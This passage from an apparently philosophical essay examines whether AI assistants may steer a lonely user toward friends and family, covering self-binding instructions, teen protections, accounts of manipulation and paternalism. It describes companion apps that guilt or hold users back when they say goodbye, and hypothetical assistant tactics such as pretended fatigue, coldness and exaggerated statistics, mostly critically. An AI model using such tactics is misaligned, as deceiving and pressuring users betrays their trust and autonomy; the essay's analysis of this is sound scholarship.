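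There is also a good case for OpenAI's rule, because the earlier decision isn't always the wiser one. Daniel might type "never mention my sister again, whatever I say later" ten minutes after a row with her, and a binding rule would hold him to what he wrote in anger. Circumstances also change. If his sister moved to Australia, seven o'clock on Sunday might be a terrible time to ring. Standing instructions to an assistant also have no natural end, whereas Odysseus knew roughly when the danger would be over.

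A delay would meet most of these worries. Daniel could make a rule that takes a day to cancel. In case he made it in anger, the assistant could ask him to confirm it the next morning before it took effect. He would give up control only briefly, and the developer could make an exception for emergencies. He could also get around the rule by opening a different chatbot. With those safeguards, Mowshowitz seems right, because a developer that cares about people's considered choices should let them protect those choices from their moods.

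Miller's advice is a gentler form of self-binding. Olson reports that Miller has people write a "Personal AI Constitution", in which they decide what they want to use AI for, and then change the chatbot's settings to match, for instance by asking for short, professional replies without flattery. They can undo these settings at any time, but having to change them back may be enough for someone who only needs a moment to reconsider.

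Daniel's actual instruction isn't binding, since he never asked the assistant to ignore him if he changed his mind, but it's still unclear how long it lasts. In the 2025 text, OpenAI told the assistant to lean toward treating earlier context as still relevant when it's unclear whether the user has moved on, and to consider how much time has passed. So if Daniel says in November that he's lonely, he hasn't withdrawn what he said in March. But if he asks what people his age do at weekends, he may be starting to withdraw it, and the assistant can answer him fully.

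### Users under 18

OpenAI gives less weight to a refusal from a teenager. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that the company worked with the American Psychological Association, and that the principles put safety first even where this conflicts with the chatbot's core functions. They also favour real-world support over counselling from the chatbot.

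OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* mentions user autonomy only in its instructions for adults, under which the model should balance autonomy with safety and helpfulness. For teenagers, OpenAI adds further safeguards, including "encouragement to seek real-world support". OpenAI also lists the under-18 principles among its hard rules, so a 15-year-old couldn't switch them off by giving Daniel's instruction.

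The three accounts of autonomy help explain why this might be fair. A 15-year-old has had less time to work out which of her desires she stands behind, and she is still having the experiences that will form her preferences. If a chatbot takes the place of friends at that age, she may never gain the confidence with people that would let her choose freely later. Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that adults should protect some of the choices a child will want to make when she grows up. The choice to have friends is plausibly one of them, and protecting it means making sure she learns how to make friends. Daniel had decades to learn this, and if he doesn't use the ability, he at least knows what he is giving up.

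But people don't suddenly become autonomous at 18, and a 17-year-old may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. The principles justify giving her more encouragement than Daniel, but not ignoring what she says. If she explains that the girls at school are cruel to her, telling her to spend more time with her classmates would be a mistake at any age, and the assistant should use what she said to decide which people to suggest.

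A company also has to determine a user's age before it can take age into account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company has, since August 2026, automatically moved people into a separate version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The L.A. Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't publish the share of teenagers that the system correctly identifies. If the system wrongly estimated that a 19-year-old was under 18, her refusal would count for less than Daniel's.

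## How encouragement becomes manipulation

Even a user who welcomes encouragement can object to how an assistant goes about it. Suppose Daniel withdraws his instruction and tells the assistant that it may mention his sister now and then. He has agreed to some encouragement, but presumably not to lies or emotional pressure. The assistant might try any of the following:

- **An honest reason.** It points out that his sister has invited him to lunch twice this month and that he enjoyed it last time, both of which are true.
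- **A well-timed reminder.** At six, when she is usually free, it reminds him that he meant to ring her back.
- **Guilt.** It says that she has rung three times without an answer, and asks how he thinks that feels for a woman living on her own.
- **Pretended fatigue or hurt.** It says that it's worn out tonight, or hurt that he only talks to it when he's bored, and suggests he ring his sister instead.
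- **Coldness.** After an hour its replies become short and dull, so that he'll give up and ring somebody.
- **An exaggerated statistic.** It says that living alone doubles his risk of dying within five years, when the research found a much smaller increase.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Many kinds of influence are neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and not all of them are obviously manipulative. For example, the smell of coffee can draw someone into a café without forcing them or giving them an argument.

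Writing about online technology in 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*. The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting his decision. Manipulation typically exploits a weakness, such as a common bias or a private worry. They think people who discover it feel like puppets because someone else influenced a decision they thought was their own.

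In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks he has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. A manipulator tries to lead someone astray by moving a lever away from the setting the manipulator himself thinks is ideal. Noggle models this on lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it happens to be true.

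Under this account, appeals to emotion can be innocent. Noggle's example is a vivid description of starving children, meant to get the listener to give their suffering its proper weight. But a man who sulks to get his choice of restaurant, when he knows it's his friend's turn to choose, is manipulating her, because he wants his preference to count for more than it should.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* focuses on why a particular method of influence was chosen. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reason to. Klenk originally called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames it *indifference*, since manipulators often plan carefully, and defines it by function instead of intention. YouTube's recommendation system selects videos that keep people watching, whether or not the videos give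 them a reason to watch. The system can therefore manipulate viewers even if nobody at the company meant it to.

Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk objects that many harmless influences don't engage reflection, and that deciding what counts as "sufficient" requires a prior view about which influences are appropriate. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems that help people choose could preserve autonomy while correcting for biases and poor information, but that the law must guard against deceptive or manipulative ones.

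Applied to the six tactics, the accounts give roughly these answers to whether the assistant is manipulating Daniel:

| Tactic | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons | Bypassing reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reason | No | No | Only if chosen purely because it works | No |
| Well-timed reminder | Only if he can't see why it comes then | No, if the call is relevant | Depends why the developer chose that time | Hardly |
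| Guilt | Not if the tactic is obvious | Only if the developer thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes, unless the aim is to show him a reason | To the extent that it stops him thinking |
| Pretended fatigue or hurt | Yes, if he believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coldness | Yes, if he can't tell what is going on | Perhaps not | Yes | Largely |
| Exaggerated statistic | Yes, if he believes it | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if chosen for its effect | Probably, since he reflects on a false figure |

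### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree that giving Daniel an honest reason is fine if the developer wants him to see it as a reason, and that pretending to be tired is manipulative if he believes it. They disagree most about whether appealing to guilt is manipulative.

Klenk uses an example of a guilt trip, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, to argue that manipulation needn't be hidden. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The tactic is obvious, but it still seems manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum disagree, because they think a person who knows that someone is trying to influence her feelings still makes her own decision, even if she makes it for a bad reason.

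Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If Janice spotted a hidden tactic by luck, her father would no longer have manipulated her. The obvious remedy would then be to teach the public to be more alert, even though the fault lies with the manipulators. Susser and his co-authors can soften this objection because they also count a tactic as a manipulative practice if it is likely to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds, though an open guilt trip still wouldn't qualify.

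Noggle's account has a different problem with guilt. It implies that a developer who sincerely believes Daniel ought to feel terrible isn't manipulating him by making him feel that way. Noggle accepts this and says that such behaviour may be wrong for other reasons, as when a sincere racist stirs up racial fears. The account still seems too generous to a developer with an exaggerated idea of what people owe their families.

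Some of what the assistant says to Daniel informs him, and some is added for effect. If he has forgotten the three calls, mentioning them gives him a reason to ring, and some guilt would be a fair response. Asking him how it must feel for a woman on her own gives him no new information and is meant to make him uncomfortable.

It is harder to say whether coldness is manipulative. Noggle uses the word "manipulation" only for influencing a person from the inside, which he compares to riding a horse, and not for changing the person's circumstances, which is more like herding cattle. A dull assistant arguably only changes Daniel's circumstances, since his belief that the conversation has become boring is true. But a lonely man may also conclude that he has said something wrong, and if the developer foresees this and relies on it, the developer is leading him astray. On Klenk's account the coldness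 is manipulative either way, because a dull reply doesn't show Daniel any reason to ring his sister. The assistant could instead say that they've been talking for an hour and ask whether he'd like to stop.

On Klenk's account, messages that look innocent can also be manipulative. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks good arguments will win the election. She would use bad ones if they worked better, so she is manipulating the voters. If a developer trains an assistant to say whatever gets the most people to phone their families, the assistant's honest reasons would be manipulative too, because it would have learned to say false things if those had worked better. Counting users' calls and visits is a good way to find out whether encouragement helps. But a developer that rewards the assistant for those calls also needs to make sure it gives people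 honest reasons.

This makes Klenk's account the most useful of the four for AI. Training can produce a tactic that nobody intended, and it's easier to check what a developer rewarded than to establish what a chatbot intends. If a model exaggerates health risks because alarming figures got people out of the house during training, Klenk's account counts that as manipulation, even if the developers would disapprove of it. An exaggeration that results only from a factual error would be a mistake rather than manipulation.

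The drawback is that the definition covers a lot. Klenk includes parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, though he suspects this is often permissible. He also says that avoiding an overly broad definition is still a challenge when applying it to generative AI. So showing that a tactic is manipulative in his sense doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

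Some companion apps already use tactics like these, but to keep people talking to the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 11.5% to 23.2% of cases, and they did so more often in longer conversations.

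The researchers tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, and after four exchanges it sent a stock message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellbeing and is owned by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

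The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described the chatbot holding the user back, sometimes physically. Because the users were simulated and had no history with the apps, the audit can't show how the apps respond to someone who has confided in them for a year. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether designers wrote these tactics into the apps or the tactics emerged from training.

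To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. Participants who got a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. The average was 0.93 messages when the chatbot said it existed solely for the user, and 1.59 when it described grabbing the user's arm. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so large partly because people who received a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing afterward.

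Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. The chatbot's promise of one more thing made them curious, and its pushier replies made some of them angry enough to write back. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

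Guilt had no detectable effect, but 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to feel guilty about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of Replika users who felt guilt and shame at deleting or neglecting a companion, and of companions that said they were hurt or frightened by it. A claim to be tired or hurt might therefore affect Daniel more, because he has talked to his assistant most evenings for months.

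### Would the same tactics be acceptable if they sent people to their friends?

De Freitas says on the Harvard Gazette podcast that he wants apps to nudge people to talk to others. An assistant could use the companion apps' tactics to do this. When Daniel says goodnight, it could tell him that he's giving up on the day early and that his sister will be sitting by the phone. Or it could tell him that his sister has news and he'll have to ring her to find out what it is.

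If she has emailed to say she has news, the last of these is true and charming. Making someone curious isn't manipulative in itself, and here the curiosity leads to something worth knowing. If the assistant made the news up, Daniel would find out within a minute of calling her and would be right to be cross.

Sending people to their friends is a better aim than keeping them on an app, and it will often do them more good. But a tactic with that aim can still be hidden, indifferent to reasons or designed to prevent reflection. Noggle's account is the only one on which the direction of the influence matters in itself, because moving a person's desire closer to what he has most reason to do doesn't lead him astray. Even on that account, an invented feeling or a false report about his sister would be manipulative, because it would give him a false belief.

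The tactics may also be bad at bringing people together. In the experiment, they drew a few more messages from people who mostly still wanted to leave. Someone who calls his sister because he feels pressured may not be good company. The tactics could also drive users away from the assistant. When De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the replies, those who read that the chatbot existed solely for the user rated their intention to quit the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 among those who read a neutral reply.

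### Manipulating someone for their own good

The case for benevolent manipulation is strongest when honest encouragement has failed. Suppose Daniel has stopped answering the door. He agrees that he should see his sister but keeps putting it off. One evening the assistant says it's too tired to talk, so he rings her out of boredom. She comes round the next day, and six months later he is much happier. People tell small lies like this for each other's benefit, and if a neighbour invented a broken shelf to get Daniel out of the house, most of us would think she was being kind.

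Noggle believes that manipulation degrades people, but he allows that it may sometimes be the only way to get someone into a better state. Whether it is permissible then depends partly on how important that state is and how far the manipulator has to lead the person astray to reach it.

One reply is that manipulation is disrespectful. Noggle thinks it is wrong because it works against a person's efforts to reason well and act on the result, and so treats them as less than a person. The assistant used Daniel's consideration for it to get him to see his sister that evening, when all he had decided was to let a tired assistant rest. His sister loses something too, because part of the value of a brother's call is that he chose to make it, and she might be less pleased if she knew why he rang. A defender can fairly answer that Daniel chose all the later visits freely, which suggests that the loss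 may be small when things turn out well.

Another reply is that manipulation destroys trust. If Daniel learns that the assistant lies when it thinks a lie will help him, he has to question everything else it tells him, including about his medicines. Noggle argues that giving up manipulation is a precondition of friendship and of any relationship based on trust. Daniel's assistant may not be a friend, but he relies on it in a similar way. The neighbour with the shelf risks one friendship, whereas a developer that permits kind lies gives all its users a reason to doubt what the assistant tells them.

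The assistant may also be wrong about what would help. If it gives Daniel an honest reason to see his sister, he can reply that she bullied him for years, and the assistant can drop the subject. If it pretends to be tired, he has no reason to mention the bullying, because he doesn't know that it's trying to get him to ring her. The neighbour can make mistakes too, but she has known him for twenty years and will notice if he comes back upset, whereas a developer is setting a policy for people it has never met.

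The risk of error is the hardest objection to answer, because it applies even if only results matter. It doesn't rule out manipulation in every case. Few people would object to a lie that would stop someone from killing himself tonight. But Daniel is in no such danger, and the argument for benevolent manipulation also assumes that honest methods won't work.

### How persuasive AI can be without hiding anything

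Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can be very effective at open persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially relevant here because the AI influenced what people did as well as what they thought.

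Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open and covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

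If social habits worked the same way, the case for benevolent manipulation would be much weaker, because developers would rarely need to deceive anyone. There would also be less reason to worry about assistants that covertly praise spending time with others. But covert argument is only one kind of hidden influence, and open persuasion isn't always honest, so the experiment doesn't directly compare manipulating people with giving them good reasons.

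The results may not carry over, for several reasons. People can change their opinion of an economic policy without doing anything, whereas Daniel has to call his sister, and she has to answer. People who want to contact an old friend often don't, so persuading him may not be enough. He also knows far more about his sister than most people know about economic policy, which should make him harder to persuade. And seeing more of her means calling week after week, while a donation takes a minute.

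These differences suggest that open persuasion may have less effect on social habits than on political opinions, while covert influence may have more. An economic policy might come up only occasionally over eight weeks, but Daniel's evenings and his family come up all the time. The assistant can also influence him through its warmth or the timing of its remarks, without making any argument. In the goodbye study, one emotionally loaded sentence changed what people did in the next minute. The political result therefore doesn't show that months of discouraging remarks about other people would barely affect him.

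Even an honest assistant could wear Daniel down if it can out-argue a champion debater. That isn't manipulation if the assistant is really trying to show him reasons, but unsolicited advice can be disrespectful even when it's honest.

### The publicity test

Developers need a way to judge messages they haven't anticipated. One option is the *publicity test*, which is to check whether an influence would still work if the user knew about it, and whether the user would accept it. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend a related principle from the philosopher John Rawls, that governments shouldn't adopt policies they couldn't defend in public.

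The honest reason passes easily because Daniel can already see what the assistant is doing. The reminder probably passes too. The assistant could explain that it mentions his sister at six because she is usually free then, and he might well thank it. Pretending to be tired stops working once he learns that the assistant isn't, and the statistic stops working once he knows the real figure. Guilt and coldness might still work after an explanation, since a dull conversation is still dull when he knows why, but he would probably resent them.

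Some evidence suggests that awareness of manipulation protects people. HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the goodbye research, reports that curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they perceived an intent to manipulate them.

But some influences work even on people who know about them. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert approaching 30 starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Michal Luria says that nearly all chatbot users know they're talking to an AI, but that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every American state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years,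 and that most of these bills focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Luria thinks they miss the point. Daniel wouldn't learn from such a reminder that the assistant goes quiet at nine to get rid of him.

This is why the test also has to include whether the user would accept the influence. But people may not object to a tactic even when they should. De Freitas tells Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation that plays on their fear of missing out. In his own experiment where people read the replies, however, they rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. They may have thought it harmless, or so familiar from advertising that it wasn't worth a complaint.

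Innocent influences can also fail the test. If the assistant praises Daniel's letter to his sister and adds that it's doing so to keep his spirits up, the praise loses much of its effect, even if it's sincere and the letter is good. Telling someone about their surprise party spoils it too. So when an influence stops working once the user knows about it, the developer should examine it more closely, but it may be innocent.

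Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that transparency about how an algorithm works can itself be manipulative. For example, a developer could publish a warm account of how much its assistant cares about users' friendships, written to win trust rather than to help people judge whether the assistant deserves it.

A developer that only imagines what users would accept is likely to imagine the answer it wants. It could find out by telling users about the encouragement. When Daniel first uses the assistant, it might explain that it sometimes mentions people he has talked about, because many users want to keep in touch with the people in their lives, and show him how to turn this off. In a trial, the developer could give this explanation to half the users who receive encouragement. If only the uninformed half rang their families more often, the encouragement probably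 worked only because they didn't know about it. If many of the informed half turned it off, the developer would know that those users didn't accept it.

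## Paternalism: who may steer a person's social life

Suppose the assistant passes the publicity test. It gives Daniel true reasons at sensible times, it has explained why it sometimes mentions the people in his life, and he could turn these mentions off in a few seconds. He might still resent it, and would probably say that his evenings are none of its business.

This is a complaint about paternalism, which can occur without dishonesty. Daniel might mean that steering him implies he can't run his own life. Or he might mean that he would accept such remarks from his sister or his doctor, but not from a software company.

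### Soft and hard, means and ends

The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term *soft paternalism* for interfering only with choices that aren't fully a person's own, such as those made while drunk or misinformed. In the classic example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. You may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. *Hard paternalism* overrides informed, voluntary choices. Feinberg rejected it as a basis for criminal law, because a reckless man's life "belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*).

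Behavioural economists often use "soft" and "hard" to describe how difficult an influence is to resist, so a reminder is soft and a ban is hard. If Daniel has thought carefully about seeing people and decided against it, a nightly reminder is soft to an economist because he can ignore it, but not in Feinberg's sense, because nothing is wrong with how Daniel made his choice. A remark from a chatbot needs far less justification than a prison sentence, but a developer can't answer Feinberg just by saying that the chatbot's encouragement is easy to ignore.

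*Means paternalism* steers people toward goals they already hold, and *ends paternalism* steers them toward goals they don't. Reminding Daniel to ring his sister is means paternalism if he wants to keep in touch with her, and ends paternalism if he would rather not. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, Cass Sunstein calls this distinction and the one between soft and hard paternalism "important but troubled". Much of the argument about encouraging human contact depends on the difficulties with the means-ends distinction.

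### The insult in being steered

A remark about his sister doesn't limit what Daniel can do, so lost liberty can't explain why he minds it. Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) offers another explanation. For Quong, you treat someone paternalistically when you try to improve some part of his life because you think poorly of his ability to look after his own interests there. He considers this wrong, other things being equal, because it treats an adult as less capable of running his life than other adults.

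Seana Shiffrin's account, in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000), is broader. She thinks paternalism is putting your own judgement or agency in place of someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think yours is better. It needn't be for their benefit. If the assistant itself answered the invitation from Daniel's sister because it writes better emails than he does, that would be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, even if the aim was to spare his sister a wait.

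On both accounts, the same sentence can be innocent or insulting depending on why the developer had the assistant produce it. If the assistant tells Daniel about a missed call from his sister just as it would tell him about one from the plumber, the developer hasn't judged him, but the developer has judged him if the assistant mentions the call because the developer thinks widowers let themselves go.

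These accounts may ask too much. *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* (Volberg 2015) argues that Quong's account would place impossible demands on us if paternalism is wrong on its face and we have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. A negative judgement can also be correct. If Daniel has told the assistant that he is hopeless at returning calls, acting on that is hardly an insult. But this defence covers only what he admitted, which doesn't show that he is bad at deciding whom he wants to see.

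### Reasons nobody asked for

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic and disrespectful when it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to handle. This can be true even though the decision is left to them.

Most people have been given good advice that implied they didn't already know it. A man who has driven for fifty years doesn't enjoy being told why he should check his mirrors, even if the reasons are excellent. If the assistant explains to Daniel that regular company is good for older people, it tells him something he has certainly heard, and he may feel that it doubts how he has managed since the funeral. It wouldn't imply that doubt by telling him that his sister has moved her lunch to Saturday.

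Philosophers who agree that giving someone unwanted reasons can be wrong disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* rejects Tsai's view that such persuasion undermines the value of a person's life, and argues that it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. On this view, Daniel's instruction in March made it objectionable for the assistant to offer its reasons, and withdrawing the instruction makes it acceptable again. But a new user who has never mentioned the subject would have little to complain about. Tsai's view can explain why she might feel patronised by the first suggestion, before she has had a chance to refuse.

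Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about a person's thinking, because it interferes with their inquiry to improve what they come to believe. An assistant that keeps giving Daniel arguments while he is still making up his mind fits this description.

Withholding reasons can also be insulting. In discussing moral disagreements, *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats giving people reasons as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If Daniel's family never argued with him because they had decided he was too fragile, he would have cause to be offended. So Tsai's argument supports telling Daniel once about things he may not know, and not repeating what he has already considered.

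### Choice engines

Sunstein has the best-developed defence of AI that steers people. His *Brave New World?* (2025) describes *choice engines*, which recommend an option after users tell them something about themselves and what they want. In a simple example, Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it listed eight breeds that matched his taste almost perfectly.

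Sunstein's argument starts from a problem with treating everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they are meant to help, who may only end up sad and ashamed. In one large sample, people would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An intervention can therefore improve choices on average and still make people worse off overall, as he points out.

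The same could happen if an assistant encouraged everyone to see friends. Sociable users might make one more call a week, while people with nobody to call might feel worse. If researchers counted only the calls, they would conclude that the encouragement had worked.

A choice engine can treat users differently. Sunstein wants it to address missing information and common biases, especially *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to what is pleasant now. Present bias leads people to harm their future selves, and he calls these harms "internalities". Daniel might intend to ring his sister on Sundays but put it off each week because the conversation he is having is more fun. A reminder would correct a mistake by his own standards, and he could refuse it.

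Sunstein allows for several degrees of pressure. A mildly paternalistic engine might recommend one option, a moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid the alternatives. An assistant could likewise suggest that Daniel ring his sister, make him confirm each evening that he wants to keep chatting, or refuse to chat until he has rung her. Only the suggestion is much like the dog recommendation.

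In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) adds that such engines can respect dignity as well as autonomy. He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending free choice largely because people know their own circumstances best. Sunstein thinks an AI can be faithful to their liberalism if it learns those circumstances from the person it advises and leaves that person free to ignore its advice.

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that bans have a stronger case when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and that nudges often do better when people differ. When people differ and are also well informed and free from bias, Sunstein thinks opposing paternalism makes a great deal of sense. People differ greatly in how much company they want, and Daniel has known his sister all his life. So even if people often underestimate how much they will enjoy contact, an assistant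 following Sunstein's reasoning has little ground for disputing Daniel's opinion of her.

### Is company a goal people already have?

Defenders of AI systems that encourage people to connect with others often present this encouragement as means paternalism. They can argue that nearly everyone wants to be happy and that company makes people happy, so an assistant that encourages company only helps people get what they want.

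But this argument would make almost anything a means. Daniel's wish to be happy would also justify steering him toward religion, marriage or a smaller house. The more vaguely a developer describes his goals, the more of its own ideas it can present as ways of reaching them. Encouragement should count as means paternalism only if it serves a goal that Daniel would recognise as his and that is specific enough for him to tell whether the advice helped, such as keeping up with his sister.

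A developer might encourage company as an end in itself. Objective-list theories, for example, hold that friendship is part of a good life whether or not a person wants it. A developer who steers a contented man toward friends for that reason is choosing an end for him. It may be a good end, but it would be untrue to say the developer is helping him with his own goals.

Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler answer that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, defends this criterion against the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that it works when people have settled preferences and need only information or a reminder. For example, if Daniel wants to return his sister's call but has forgotten, a reminder clearly makes him better off by his own judgement.

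Sugden thinks the phrase fails when a person's judgement depends on how someone presents the choice. In Sunstein's example, Thomas will agree to an operation if his doctor stresses the benefits and refuse it if she stresses the risks. Sunstein suggests Thomas will be happy with his decision either way. But Sugden imagines him looking at a medical website on his way to the operating theatre, seeing the risks first, and wishing he had refused. Thomas can't tell his doctor which presentation to use, because his answer depends on the presentation.

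Daniel could easily be like Thomas. He would love to see his sister if the assistant reminds him how she laughed at the wedding, but not if it reminds him of the drive home in the dark. We could resolve this by supposing that bias is distorting his true preference, but Sugden calls that idea psychologically ungrounded, since there may be no such preference for the assistant to discover. In that case, the developer determines whether Daniel wants to see her by deciding which memory the assistant mentions.

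Sugden accepts that people who admit to a self-control problem are a different case, but he doubts there are as many of them as Sunstein thinks. Sunstein asked people in a survey whether they had any such problem, large or small, and began the question with "Many people believe", which Sugden says is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people sign up for help. A British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online users a button to lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, roughly 1 in 900.

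Developers could copy this test by offering a setting that reminds users to contact people they choose. Sign-ups would undercount those who need help, because some people who put off calling relatives will also put off finding the setting. But someone who turns it on has made contact one of their own goals, so the reminders hardly count as paternalism. Sugden makes a similar objection to Sunstein's claim that satnavs are paternalistic, saying that the word no longer means anything useful if it covers all the expertise people voluntarily hire.

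### Losing the habit of deciding

*Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute's reply to Sunstein, accepts that choice engines could improve people's decisions and leave every option open. But it argues that Mill valued choosing because people develop judgement by using it. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may get a better car and better insurance each time, but lose the ability to tell whether the recommendations are good, and so have little idea when to opt out.

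The process could also reinforce itself, because the more often the engine is right, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice she gets at deciding for herself. And because the engine decides what counts as a bias, it can gradually come to define what she "really" wants. The Cosmos Institute cites an experiment in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but then 17% worse in an exam without it. This supports the worry about lost practice, though school exercises differ from deciding whom to have lunch with.

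Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more concerned with who controls the steering. He doubts anyone would buy an agent that confronts them with gruesome warnings about the drinks they like, so he thinks many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI. He also thinks personalisation makes nudges harder to criticise, because everyone can see a warning label and argue about it in public, but users who are each nudged differently have no shared experience to complain about. Daniel's neighbour, whose assistant never mentions family, couldn't tell him whether Daniel's assistant was behaving oddly.

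This is a serious problem for Sunstein, because he proposes personalisation to fix the harm that uniform nudges do. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing its rules for when the assistant brings up other people, and by letting outside researchers test those rules. Koralus is less convincing about what people would buy. People hire personal trainers to make them do things they dislike, and a man might well pay for an assistant that nags him to ring his sister.

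Encouraging human contact also differs from recommending a car, because on the relational view of autonomy good company strengthens a person's judgement. The danger is that the assistant takes over too much of the relationship. If it reminds a man that his sister's birthday is on Friday, he still has to think about what she would like. But if it chooses the present, writes the card and suggests what to talk about at lunch, he may know her less well even though he sees her more often.

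Koralus proposes that AI ask people open questions, as Socrates did, rather than frame their choices for them. This would leave more of the thinking to Daniel. But an assistant that asks him every night what he values in a sister has still chosen the subject, and such persistent questioning can be intrusive, as it was when Socrates did it.

### Friends, doctors, governments and companies

*Standing* is a party's right to comment on or steer someone's life. An old friend has standing to tell Daniel that he is turning into a hermit, because the friend knows him, would have to face him if the remark hurt, and has probably heard harsher criticism from Daniel over the years. If a stranger on a bus said the same thing with equal concern, Daniel would be entitled to tell him to mind his own business.

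A doctor has standing to advise Daniel because she is trained and he went to see her. That standing covers his health, so she can ask whether he spends time with other people and explain why it matters. She would exceed it if she told him which of his relatives deserved a visit.

Governments are more distant, which may be an advantage. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals and avoid an awkward relationship with the person concerned. It also rejects Quong's view that a government denies people's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about their abilities. An assistant that has inferred from Daniel's typing that he is lonely singles him out in a way that a public campaign about loneliness doesn't. Tailoring the advice to him makes it more accurate but also more likely to offend.

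The company behind the assistant has few of these claims. It may know more about Daniel's week than his friends do, but nobody there has met him. He can't tease it back or vote it out, though he can switch to a competitor. Its best claim concerns its own product, much as a pub landlord can tell a regular he has had enough to drink because the landlord has been serving him. The company can have the assistant mention that it and Daniel have been talking for two hours, and should avoid making it a replacement for his family. That claim doesn't entitle the company to tell him how often to see his family.

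Daniel can give the company more standing by asking for help. He can also withdraw that standing, which would be harder to do with his sister.

### Two suspicions about companies

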